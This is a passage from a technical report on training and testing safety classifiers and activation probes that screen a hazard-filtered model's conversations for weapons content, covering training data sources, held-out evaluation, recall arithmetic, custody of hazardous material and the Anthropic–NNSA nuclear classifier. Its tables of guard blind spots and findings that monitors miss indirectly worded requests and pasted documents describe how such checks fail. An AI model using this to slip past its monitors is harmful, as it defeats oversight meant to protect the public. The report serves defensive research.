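For a weapons guard, the main problem with this method is that a model writes the answer from memory. A generator whose training data was filtered for hazards would produce nonsense, so the developer would again need an unfiltered, helpful-only model. The developer could instead leave the passage in the prompt and ask the model to rewrite it as a reply. O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they used Llama 3.1 8B to turn papers into lectures and articles. Their filtered models also answered questions well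 when given the relevant abstract, which suggests that a filtered model could do the rewriting if the developer trained it to comply.

Some extra safeguards would make it harder for a generator to use documents in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues also applied circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, their filtered models failed to answer the questions even with the abstract in the prompt. A generator trained with the suppression method of Glarou and Jaggi might also struggle, because that training damages its grasp of the subject more than filtering does.

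A filtered model could help check the requests. When O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions from abstracts, they asked for ones that experts could answer from memory, that other people would find hard, and that anyone could answer with the abstract at hand. The filtered generator is a convenient substitute for the non-expert. If it answers a question correctly only when it is given the passage, the question depends on the passage's contents. If it can answer without the passage, the question is probably too general, like the one about diets.

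### Near-misses from the same journals

Journals are a good source of near-misses because harmless and hazardous papers from the same journal share their style, layout and much of their vocabulary. Li and colleagues used keywords to exclude papers on the test's biosecurity topics from the WMDP collection's general biology papers, so those that remain are too far from the boundary between harmless and hazardous to help much in training the guard.

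The documents that the term list flagged and a knowledgeable reader then cleared are better candidates, because they contain the suspicious vocabulary but are harmless. Llama 3.3 70B cleared about 89% of the flagged web documents it read, so there are plenty of them. The developer would have to leave out the documents about basketball tournaments and keep the vaccine research, and even a filtered model can probably tell those topics apart. But deciding which of the vaccine papers are safe requires an expert or an unfiltered model.

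Both halves of each pair should go through the same conversion, with the same model writing the requests and restyling the answers. Otherwise the guard could learn to recognise the conversion.

### Training a guard to read hazardous text but not write it

The removed documents can also help earlier, when a laboratory that filters all its models has to build its guard on one of them. The laboratory could train that model further on the removed documents, but the guard would then be able to write hazardous text itself.

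Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, propose a way round this, which they call SLUNG (selective loss to understand but not generate). A classifier first sorts the tokens of a document into a high-risk set $H$ and a low-risk set $S$. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{x_i \in S} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{x_i \in H} f_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}).$$

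Here $p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to the next token, given all the tokens before it. Low-risk tokens are trained on as in ordinary language modelling. For high-risk tokens, the developer chooses a different function $f_\theta$. The masked version sets it to zero, so the model isn't trained to produce those tokens. The unlikelihood version sets it to $\log(1 - p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}))$, which penalises the model for giving them high probability. In both versions the high-risk tokens stay in the model's context, so it still has to learn to use them to predict the harmless text that follows.

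Wang and colleagues tested this with toxic language. They took OLMo 1B, an open model whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data, and repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its training, replacing about 5% of the text with Reddit documents that had failed the same filter. A classifier scored each sentence in these documents, labelling 34 million tokens as definitely toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 97 million as harmless. The masked version treated both toxic groups as high-risk. The unlikelihood version treated only the definitely toxic group as high-risk, because penalising borderline text slightly damaged the model.

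The team then trained linear probes on 8,000 online comments and tested them on 2,000 others to measure how well each model recognised toxicity. It also had the models continue 2,000 prompts to measure how much toxicity they produced. The original OLMo was the least toxic and the worst at recognising toxicity. Ordinary training on all the Reddit text improved recognition but made the model's output far more toxic. The models trained with the two versions of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model, and their output was much less toxic.

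Another model, trained only on the harmless sentences from the Reddit documents, was no better than the original at recognising toxicity, so familiarity with the site and its style evidently wasn't enough. If the same is true of weapons, a developer can't replace hazardous passages with harmless papers from the same journals, however closely they match. In a shorter experiment, the masked version kept improving at recognition as the team increased the toxic text from 20 million to 320 million tokens.

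SLUNG's success with toxicity may not carry over to technical hazards, which are harder to recognise. People can usually recognise an insult from its wording, but they may need years of training to see that a laboratory procedure is dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues similarly distinguish tendencies such as toxicity, which require no precise knowledge, from scientific facts, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents.

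A second experiment by Wang and colleagues tested something closer to factual knowledge. They trained OLMo on short texts about invented authors and marked only the authors' names as high-risk. The masked model gave a name in 4% of its answers, compared with 34% after ordinary training. It still answered 21% of questions about the authors fully correctly, compared with 28% after ordinary training and 3.5% before either kind of training. With weapons, the developer wants to hide the facts themselves, so the labels would have to cover every token that reveals one. The model would learn to write any tokens the labels missed.

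Rathi and Radford applied nearly the same masking to medical text. A model that still sees the masked tokens may form a useful internal representation of them, so they also tested a stricter version that replaces the tokens with a placeholder. That representation could leak knowledge from a public generator, but forming it is the purpose of training a guard. However, their smallest token-filtered models had trouble telling medical fields apart, so a guard built this way might detect that an answer is about virology but be unable to classify it as dangerous or safe.

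## How the source of examples affects what the guard recognizes

A guard's decisions depend on its training examples and on the knowledge its underlying model already had. Good examples may not help much if that model lacks the background to classify them, and a model with that background can still learn the wrong rule from one-sided examples. A developer that filters hazardous text out of the training data for all its models faces both problems, because the filter limits which models can write the examples and which can become the guard.

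### What the underlying model contributes

The chemical-weapons guards that Sharma and colleagues built wrongly flagged advanced chemistry questions far more often than simple ones. They flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They also blocked 3.4% of a sample of 1,000 ordinary user queries about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused by itself.

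The team thinks judging complex technical text requires knowledge of the field that the guards may not have. A comparison of guards of different sizes supports this. When the team set the guards to be equally robust, the larger ones generally flagged fewer harmless questions from both tests. The team also trained guards from models of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger guards consistently caught more attacks. The examples were no better for the larger guards, so the gain must have come from the model.

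But a larger model also reads long or convoluted text better, and these experiments can't separate that from its greater knowledge of chemistry. They also don't show how a large model with gaps in its knowledge would perform. GPQA is not about weapons, so the guards seem to lack advanced ordinary chemistry, and a narrow filter would leave most of that in the training data. A broad filter, like the one O'Brien and colleagues used for biology, removes a lot of legitimate science too. A guard built on a broadly filtered model would probably flag even more of working scientists' questions.

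The examples may also be part of the cause, because the harmless ones that Sharma and colleagues generated included little advanced chemistry. In preliminary experiments, the team reduced false positives by finding harmless categories that a guard blocked too often, adding them to the constitution and retraining the guard. A developer could do the same for advanced chemistry, but would need an expert or a knowledgeable model to write the examples.

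A guard needs training as well as knowledge. The team prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a guard, giving it instructions and 32 training examples but no fine-tuning. It did worse than guards fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of subject knowledge more directly when they built the classifier for their medical filter. They compared several backbones (the pretrained models a classifier is built on) by training a simple probe on each to mark medical tokens. The table gives the F1 scores. About three-quarters of the validation documents were academic papers, while the test used only web pages.

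| Backbone | Validation (mostly papers) | Test (web pages) |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-Large, 395 million parameters | 0.794 | 0.812 |
| New model trained on educational web text, 65 million | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Two models reading in opposite directions, 61 million each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with biomedical papers as half the training text | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger pair, 113 million | 0.844 | 0.885 |
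| Largest pair, 224 million | 0.856 | 0.894 |

Rathi and Radford conclude that small models suited to the task can beat larger general ones. The table supports that, but it gives little evidence that biomedical text made the difference. Adding the biomedical papers raised the validation score by 0.004 and lowered the test score by 0.003. Changing the architecture and increasing the size both helped much more. The papers may have helped the classifier with other papers but not with web pages, though differences this small could also be chance.

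The task was also easy for a model with little knowledge, because marking medical words only requires a sense of the topic, which even filtered models have. Subject knowledge should matter more when a guard has to tell a dangerous answer from a near-miss, but Rathi and Radford did not test their backbones on such a task.

### Guards that read the protected model's activations

A guard can also use the knowledge of the model it protects. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues used a linear probe that reads Claude's activations as it answers. At each token, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations from every layer and converts it into a probability that the exchange is harmful. During training, they averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a block.

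On about 7,000 red-team exchanges, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through roughly 1.4% of attacks. That almost matched a separate guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the probe with the guard gave the best results. The probe and the guard tended to make different mistakes, while two separately fine-tuned guards agreed more often.

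In the finished system, about 5.5% of traffic goes on from the probe to a fine-tuned guard. The final score for those exchanges is

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{guard}},$$

where each $z$ is a score before its conversion to a probability. The protected model's activations therefore still carry more than half the weight in the final decision.

No one seems to have tested such a probe on a hazard-filtered generator. Filtered models can represent a text's topic, so the probe could probably detect that an exchange concerns virology, but they may not distinguish kinds of text within that topic. Detecting the topic may be enough for the first stage, which only decides what to send on to the second. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI uses a first stage that checks only whether content relates to biology. But a topic check would also send on harmless text such as biology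 homework, so the second stage would process more text and cost more to run.

In the second stage, a filtered generator's activations would probably do little to separate a dangerous exchange from a safe one. A probe that reads those activations might also react to unfamiliarity rather than danger, and flag harmless subjects that the generator rarely saw in training. The developer would do better to give the fine-tuned guard most of the weight and, if possible, build that guard from an unfiltered model.

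Any test of such a probe should also include many conversations in which the user pastes in a hazardous document, since a filtered generator can still explain that document.

### How well one kind of example stands in for another

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) comes closest to directly comparing generated and real training data. Checkervarty trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to detect high-stakes situations, replies that could injure someone, and replies that followed the user's instructions. Four models wrote the training examples, and he tested each probe on existing datasets that it had not trained on. He also trained probes on "real" examples from the same datasets as the tests, though people did not necessarily write those examples.

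The scores are AUROC, the probability that the guard rates a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Probes typically needed only about 7 to 11 generated examples of the kind being tested to reach half of their maximum improvement. The three tasks differed mainly in how well training on one kind of example prepared a probe for the others. Checkervarty measured this by training probes on one kind and testing them on the remaining kinds from the same collection.

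| Task | Generated examples | Real examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 0.80 | 0.59 |

Transfer looked better on generated text in all three tasks. One likely reason is that a model's writing stays similar from one kind of conversation to the next, so a probe detects the new kind more easily than it should. A developer who measures transfer on generated text alone will probably overestimate how well the guard detects hazards missing from its training set.

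Generated examples can also fall well short of real ones. When the writer models had only a definition of the task and one pair of examples, probes for instruction-following averaged 0.71 even with 590 training examples. The same type of probe reached 0.98 when trained on text from the test's own datasets. Part of that gap comes from knowing what the test looks like, which developers often don't know before release.

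These probes detect everyday harms, and probes for weapons content could behave differently. Nobody appears to have trained the same weapons guard once on human-written examples and once on generated ones. Cheng and colleagues' experience with health advice and Chen and colleagues' experience with pretraining documents are further reasons not to rely on generated text alone.

Changing the writer model had little effect on how many examples Checkervarty's probes needed. The writer, the probed model and the level of detail in the prompt together accounted for less than 10% of the variation, compared with 42–45% for the task and test dataset. Using many writers is a common way to add variety. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, used 74 open models to write pairs of risky examples and near-misses. This should vary the style and reduce the influence of one model's habits,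 but it won't fill a gap in knowledge that all the writers share. Such a gap matters more for weapons than for most subjects. Listing the stages of misuse that the guard has to cover and getting a few good examples of each would probably help more.

### Borrowing examples from another hazard

Martin and Roger's monitor gained 75% as much from training on cyber harm as from training on agent transcripts, but cyber harm was also the training subject closest to the agents' tasks. It is still unknown whether chemical and biological weapons are similar enough that training on one would help a guard recognize the other.

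The guards that flagged chemical harm after training only on cyber attacks had learned a broader rule than the prompt gave them. Martin and Roger also trained a model to detect harm, then showed it similar conversations and asked whether the user was French. The model answered yes for the harmful ones, although it had answered correctly before the training. In both cases, the models had learned a rule from the examples and relied too little on the written instructions.

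Broad rules can help when examples are scarce. A guard trained only on examples about chemical weapons might flag an openly malicious request about a biological weapon. It is less likely to recognise a hazardous technical question that shows no bad intent, because the only sign of the hazard is in the biology. A developer who tests the guard on openly malicious requests could therefore overestimate its coverage.

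Training on general instructions largely corrected both faults, but the order of training mattered. Martin and Roger had 3,000 classification examples, each with a single word to predict, and 200,000 instruction examples totaling about 800 million words and word-pieces. When they mixed the two sets, the instruction examples overwhelmed the classification training, but most of its benefit survived when they did it first.

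In another experiment, the team improved a classifier without any outside labels. The model reasoned about each item before labelling it, then trained on its own labels to answer without reasoning. After five rounds, it was almost as good as a model trained on the correct labels. This works only if the model already knows enough to label most items correctly. An unfiltered model might improve itself this way on weapons text, but a filtered one would mostly reinforce its own mistakes.

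### When the guard learns the wording

The source of an example also affects how it is worded, and model-written requests tend to be explicit. Karne (2026) measured how much this matters in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*. A model rewrote 647 harmful requests from three public collections so that each had an indirect, a direct and a blunt version with the same aim.

Gemma 4 31B answered 340 of the indirect requests but only 12 of the blunt ones. Both guards were also worse at catching the indirect requests. With thresholds set to flag 1% of ordinary traffic, Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of the blunt requests and 15% of the indirect ones, and Qwen3Guard caught 99% and 40%.

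To see whether better examples would help, Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and tested it on others. He tried several combinations of training data, with these results:

| Training examples | Indirect harmful requests caught | Indirect harmless requests wrongly flagged | Average recall on 24 other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 24% | 0.6% | 44% |
| Harmful requests as first written, ordinary harmless ones | 42% | 0.2% | 46% |
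| The same, plus near-misses from OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 33% |
| Three wordings of harmful requests, ordinary harmless ones | 98% | 16.1% | 64% |
| Three wordings of both | 89% | 1.1% | 55% |
| Three wordings of both, plus near-misses from OR-Bench | 91% | 2.1% | 44% |

The first column counts only requests that Gemma had answered. When indirect wording appeared only in harmful examples, the guard learned to treat it as a sign of harm and flagged 16.1% of harmless requests phrased indirectly. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings almost eliminated this problem but reduced recall somewhat.

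Training on OR-Bench, a public set of near-misses (harmless prompts that sound risky), taught the guard the reverse. Many of these prompts are indirect, so without indirect harmful requests to balance them, the guard learned to let indirect phrasing through and missed almost all harmful requests in that style. The guard trained on both wordings avoided this problem on Karne's own requests, but the near-misses wiped out its gains on the other 24 tests. Near-misses from one source can therefore make a guard worse if the hazardous examples come from another source and are worded differently.

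Fine-tuning also made the guard too sensitive to violent words in harmless questions, such as how to "kill" a computer program. It flagged 9.4% of such questions after training on both sets of wordings, up from 0.4% before any fine-tuning. Karne reduced this to 4.8% by adding harmless requests with violent words in all three wordings and penalising the guard for changing its original scores on harmless text. But this version caught fewer requests that used persuasion.

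The results cover general harms in single English messages. Language models wrote the different versions, and the model that did the rewriting refused the most sensitive categories, so the data probably contains little about serious weapons. Even so, it seems sound as a general rule to include every style from the hazardous examples in the harmless ones. If experts write the hazardous requests and a model writes all the near-misses, the guard can learn to tell who wrote a request instead of whether it is hazardous.

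Rewording takes little knowledge of the hazard, so a hazard-filtered generator could reword experts' requests and near-misses in the same range of styles. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a similar step, in which a model rewrites some of the generated requests to sound more like what real people write.

Adding a probe may not fix the problem. Karne tested monitors on 344 requests that Gemma refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. The three monitors that read Gemma's activations missed 259 to 270 of these requests, and the text guards missed 153 to 321. Combining monitors rarely beat the best single one at the same false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues got a much better result by combining a probe with a guard, but their system also read the answer, which can be obviously dangerous even when the request is indirect, unless the answer is disguised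 too.

### Testing on a source the guard has not seen

A guard that has learned a source's style will do well on any test from that source. Fomin (2026) measured this effect in *When Benchmarks Lie* by training probes to pick out the malicious prompts in 18 combined datasets of jailbreaks, other attacks, harmful requests and ordinary prompts. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of 0.996 when every dataset was in both the training and test data. Its AUROC fell to 0.912 when he held out one dataset at a time from training and tested on that dataset. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

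Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was enough to get the label right. Fomin found that a separate classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. The datasets that contained both labels still had a large gap, so balancing the labels within each source is not enough. He also tried several standard methods for making a classifier depend less on the source of its examples, such as giving some examples more weight, but none closed the gap.

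For a guard, holding out one source at a time means calculating

$$\text{score}_i = M\big(f_{D \setminus D_i},\; D_i\big).$$

Here $D_i$ is all the material from source $i$, $f_{D \setminus D_i}$ is a guard trained on everything else, and $M$ is the measure of interest, such as recall. In practice, the developer could do this:

1. Record the source of every example, including which model or group of experts wrote it. Keep translations and rewordings with the original.
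2. Leave out one source, both its hazardous examples and its near-misses, and train the guard on the rest.
3. Set the threshold on ordinary traffic, then measure recall and the false-positive rate on the missing source.
4. Repeat for each source and look at the worst results as well as the average.
5. Train the final guard on all the sources except one, and keep that one for later tests.

A model that writes training examples should not also write the test examples or the grading rubrics, because the test would then share the training set's gaps. Models from the same developer may have trained on much the same text, so a test written by experts or an unrelated model is safer.

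This procedure needs at least two sources of hazardous examples. A developer who got every hazardous answer from one unfiltered model can't leave that model out, because the guard would have no hazardous answers to learn from. In that case, even a few dozen expert-checked answers, or passages from published papers, would make a useful test set.

A drop in score can also have more than one cause. If only the experts covered a hazard, leaving out their examples removes the content as well as their style. The developer can separate the two by having a second source cover the same hazard. If recall on the experts' examples then stays high, their style didn't cause the drop.

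### Calculating recall across types of misuse

A single recall figure can hide a serious weakness. If $w_i$ is the share of hazardous traffic of type $i$ and $r_i$ is the guard's recall on that type, overall recall is

$$R = \sum_i w_i r_i.$$

The following numbers are invented to show how this works:

| Type of hazardous request | Share of generated test | Share in actual use | Recall | Contribution in actual use |
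|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated openly | 70% | 50% | 98% | 49.0 points |
| Disguised with a known jailbreak | 28% | 30% | 95% | 28.5 points |
| Indirectly worded | 2% | 15% | 60% | 9.0 points |
| Explain a pasted technical document | 0% | 5% | 20% | 1.0 point |
| All types | 100% | 100% | | 87.5 points |

In actual use, the guard catches 87.5% of hazardous requests. On the generated test, its recall is

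$$0.70 \times 0.98 + 0.28 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.60 = 0.964.$$

The test overstates the guard's performance by almost nine percentage points because it contains few indirect requests and no pasted documents. The calculation also helps a developer decide which examples to look for next. Raising recall on openly stated requests to 100% would add only one point, while raising recall on pasted documents from 20% to 80% would add three.

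When the generator is hazard-filtered, pasted documents deserve even more attention than their share suggests, because they supply the knowledge the generator lacks. The shares can also change quickly. If attackers discover that the guard misses most pasted documents, they will use pasted documents, and recall against those attackers will be close to 20% regardless of the average.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty, even when the guard makes no mistakes. Suppose the true miss rate is $p$ and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no misses in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level:

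$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a guard that misses nothing in 300 tests could still have a miss rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 tests without a miss.

The rule applies to each type separately. If only 15 of the 300 tests involved pasted documents, the guard could pass all 15 and still miss 18% of requests with pasted documents. Rewordings of the same question also aren't independent tests of whether the guard knows the subject. The thousands of disguised requests that Sharma and colleagues used came from only ten questions, and a guard that recognized all ten could still miss about a quarter of other questions on the subject.

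### Typical blind spots

No study has compared all these sources on the same guard. The table therefore combines the results above with what each source is likely to leave out, assuming that the guard gets most of its hazardous examples from that source.

| Main source of hazardous examples | What the guard may miss | What it may wrongly flag |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered writer model | Indirect or untidy requests, and anything the model doesn't know | Advanced science that the harmless examples don't cover |
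| Hazard-filtered generator | Competent answers, and questions about a single step of a process | Ordinary questions about the removed subject |
| Subject experts | Disguised requests, long answers and details too sensitive to write down | Legitimate research close to the hazard |
| Red teams | Clear, competent answers, and hazards that attackers failed to extract | Harmless role-play, codes and other methods that attackers use |
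| Published literature | Hazardous answers in a chatbot's tone, and practical advice that papers leave out | Academic writing on the subject |
| Removed documents | Conversational requests, and hazardous text that the filter failed to catch | Medicine, news and other text that the filter removed by mistake |
| Examples of another hazard | Technical text with no obvious sign of bad intent | Harms that the guard's policy doesn't cover |

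## Who must hold the hazardous material

A developer who has trained a guard on hazardous examples usually still has them, and often the model that wrote them. The hazard-filtered model that the guard protects contains little of the dangerous knowledge, so a thief or a dishonest employee would look for the examples or the model that wrote them. Someone has to store both securely or destroy them.

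### What each source leaves behind

| Material | Who usually holds it | How long the developer needs it | Can the developer delete it after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer model's weights | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public | Until the examples are finished, and again for major updates | Yes, if it keeps the examples |
| Generated answers | The developer | Until it has trained and tested the guard, and again for retraining | Yes, if it keeps the writer model |
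| Experts' questions, rubrics and notes | The experts and whoever commissioned them | As long as they serve as a test | Only its own copies |
| Red-team transcripts | The developer, and possibly the red teamers | Until it has retrained the guard and repeated the attacks | Only its own copies |
| Removed documents | The developer, with most originals still in journals or online | Until it has picked out and converted the useful passages | Yes, but the originals remain |
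| A guard built on an unfiltered model | The developer, on the servers that run it | As long as the public model is in service | No |

The writer model is the most versatile of these, because it can answer questions that nobody thought to include in the training set. The generated answers cover less, but they are easier to steal and to use, since reading them takes no special hardware. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues' takes up about 14 gigabytes, and frontier models are far larger. If the 46,623 dialogues that Martin and Roger kept averaged 500 words each, the set would take up about 140 megabytes.

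A developer rarely needs to keep both the writer model and the answers it wrote. It can generate similar answers again from the writer and the original prompts, or retrain the guard from the answers alone. If the writer is an open-weight model, deleting the answers makes more sense, since anyone can download the model. If the developer trained the writer specially, deleting the writer removes the greater danger. However, developers keep revising their guards, and without the writer they can't easily add a new kind of hazard to the training. In either case, deletion has to include backups and intermediate versions of the model.

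The removed documents are less sensitive individually, because most are already public and many are harmless. The danger is that having them sorted saves an attacker a lot of searching. A developer could delete the text and keep only each document's location and filter score, but an attacker could still use that list to find the highest-scoring documents.

Ordinary use of the public model also creates hazardous material. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study and fix jailbreaks (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). Successful attacks in such logs make good training examples, so a developer has a reason to keep them longer. If the generator is hazard-filtered, most of the danger in the logs would come from documents users pasted in.

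The guard is the hardest item to deal with because the developer has to keep it running. If it started as an unfiltered model, every copy contains the knowledge that the filter kept out of the generator. A guard that started as a filtered model may also learn some of that knowledge during training. For instance, the language-modelling term in Sharma and colleagues' training loss teaches the guard to predict its hazardous examples. Nobody seems to have measured how well such a guard could write hazardous text if retrained to do so. Leaving the hazardous tokens out of the language-modelling term, as the masked version of SLUNG does, should reduce the risk.

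### The nuclear classifier

In one documented case, a developer and a government agency divided the sensitive material between them. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to build a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons.

The work grew out of red teaming. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests took place in a top secret environment, so the agency's experts could try their attacks without showing Anthropic's ordinary staff anything classified. Anthropic believed this was the first time a frontier model had been used in such an environment.

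After a year of this, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, as Anthropic explained in 2025. The indicators distinguish conversations that might concern weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic, and kept other information classified. Anthropic's staff then turned the list into a classifier, but Anthropic doesn't say whether they trained it on examples or only gave a model written instructions.

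Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and NNSA couldn't share its secrets, so they tested the classifier on synthetic data. NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then used the agency's comments to refine the classifier and repeated the process.

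The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. These figures also show how Anthropic made up the test. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, the share $h$ of concerning prompts must satisfy

$$(1 - 0.948)\,h = 1 - 0.962, \qquad h = \frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 0.73.$$

In a test of 300 prompts, about 219 would be concerning and 81 harmless. Even if the classifier flagged none of the harmless prompts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or higher if the generated prompts resemble each other.

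When real threats are rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most of a classifier's flags false alarms. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 is concerning and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would raise about ten false alarms for every concerning conversation.

When Anthropic began running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear weapons after news from the Middle East led many people to discuss them. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as discussions of current events. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic red teamers who didn't know it was running. This is a useful check, but the red teamers were using deliberately concerning prompts, and someone with a real weapons project might be more careful.

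A developer with a hazard-filtered generator could copy much of this method. The risk indicators serve the same purpose as a constitution, and people with the right knowledge wrote them without having to produce full hazardous answers. But the developer would still need such answers to train an output classifier. An agency could train the guard on classified answers inside its own network, but it might then have to treat the guard's weights as classified too, in which case the developer couldn't use them in a public service. Testing is easier to divide between the two, because the developer could send a finished guard to the agency, which would run it on secret examples and return only the scores.

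Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI companies, so that others could work with NNSA in the same way. In early 2026, however, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Defense Department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and its uses of Anthropic technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

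In August, a judge in Northern California called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But a month later, Anthropic lost its legal fight against the designation (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Neither Anthropic nor NNSA appears to have said publicly what happened to the classifier partnership.

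### Choosing a holder

The developer is the obvious holder for any hazardous material it uses often. It already has to protect the weights of its commercial models, and it can't retrain a guard quickly if another organisation controls the examples. But if one company holds everything, one dishonest employee or one break-in could expose the writer model, the answers and the tests together. The developer can reduce this risk by storing them separately and giving each employee access to only one.

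**A government body** is the natural holder for the most sensitive nuclear material because it can hold classified information and employ people who understand it. The main drawback, as Anthropic's dispute shows, is that a partnership can be disrupted for reasons unrelated to the guard. A developer that relies on an agency should keep enough unclassified material to maintain the guard without the agency's help. Small companies may also struggle to get an agency's attention, and a company may not want to depend on a foreign government.

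**A specialist contractor or non-profit** could serve several developers, including small ones. Scale AI already does something similar with the private half of FORTRESS. Outside organisations seem willing to do such work. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test its safeguards before the release of Fable 5. But each additional organisation adds staff and computers to protect, and a small non-profit is unlikely to have the security of a large laboratory.

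A consortium could pay for one set of expert examples instead of having every member commission its own. There would be fewer copies to protect, and developers that can't afford experts would benefit most. But guards trained on the same examples would tend to miss the same attacks, and a theft would affect every member at once. Sharing indicators and testing methods, as Anthropic proposed, avoids most of these problems.

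Dividing the material by how often the developer needs it probably makes the most sense. The developer would keep the writer model or the generated answers, and an outside body would hold the expert-written test. This arrangement also prevents the developer from accidentally training on the test. The outside body could report recall for each type of misuse without revealing the questions, but the developer would then find it harder to work out why the guard failed.

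### Legal limits

In the United States, the strictest rules cover nuclear weapons. Restricted Data is a legal category of classified nuclear information. Under the current federal rules in eCFR's *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, new information can become Restricted Data only if it concerns the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy.

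An older edition of the rules suggests that information doesn't have to come from the government to be classified. The section on privately generated information in the Code of Federal Regulations' *No comment policy* (2013) allowed the Department of Energy to classify material that people had produced without a government contract. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary had to make that decision personally and in writing. The department has since reorganised these rules, so a developer would need a lawyer to check the current text.

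A team's writer model could therefore produce something the government later classifies, even if the model learned only from public documents. The team would then have to secure or surrender its own files. It can reduce this risk by training a nuclear guard on requests and near-misses instead of asking the model for detailed design answers. The 2013 edition also had a "no comment" rule that stopped people authorised to hold such information from confirming the accuracy of classified information that had become public. So a developer can't expect a nuclear official to mark a generated answer as right or wrong, the way a chemist might mark an unclassified one.

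Export controls apply more widely. US export rules have long covered software, source code and electronic transfers of non-public technical data (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*). Sharing controlled data with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export (a "deemed export"). A team that stores detailed technical answers may therefore need a licence before letting a foreign colleague label them or copying them to a server abroad. Published papers are generally exempt, so the removed documents should cause fewer problems than new expert notes. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations separately cover technical data about military items.

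In June 2026, the US Commerce Department went further and applied export controls to model access. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or the closely related Mythos 5, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

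Two weeks later, a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. In Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, the law firm Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power yet. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

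Still, the same approach would be very disruptive if the department applied it to a writer model. Foreign researchers could no longer query the model, even from the developer's own offices. A developer with an international team might prepare by keeping a record of who needs access to what and making sure the guard doesn't depend on one foreign employee.

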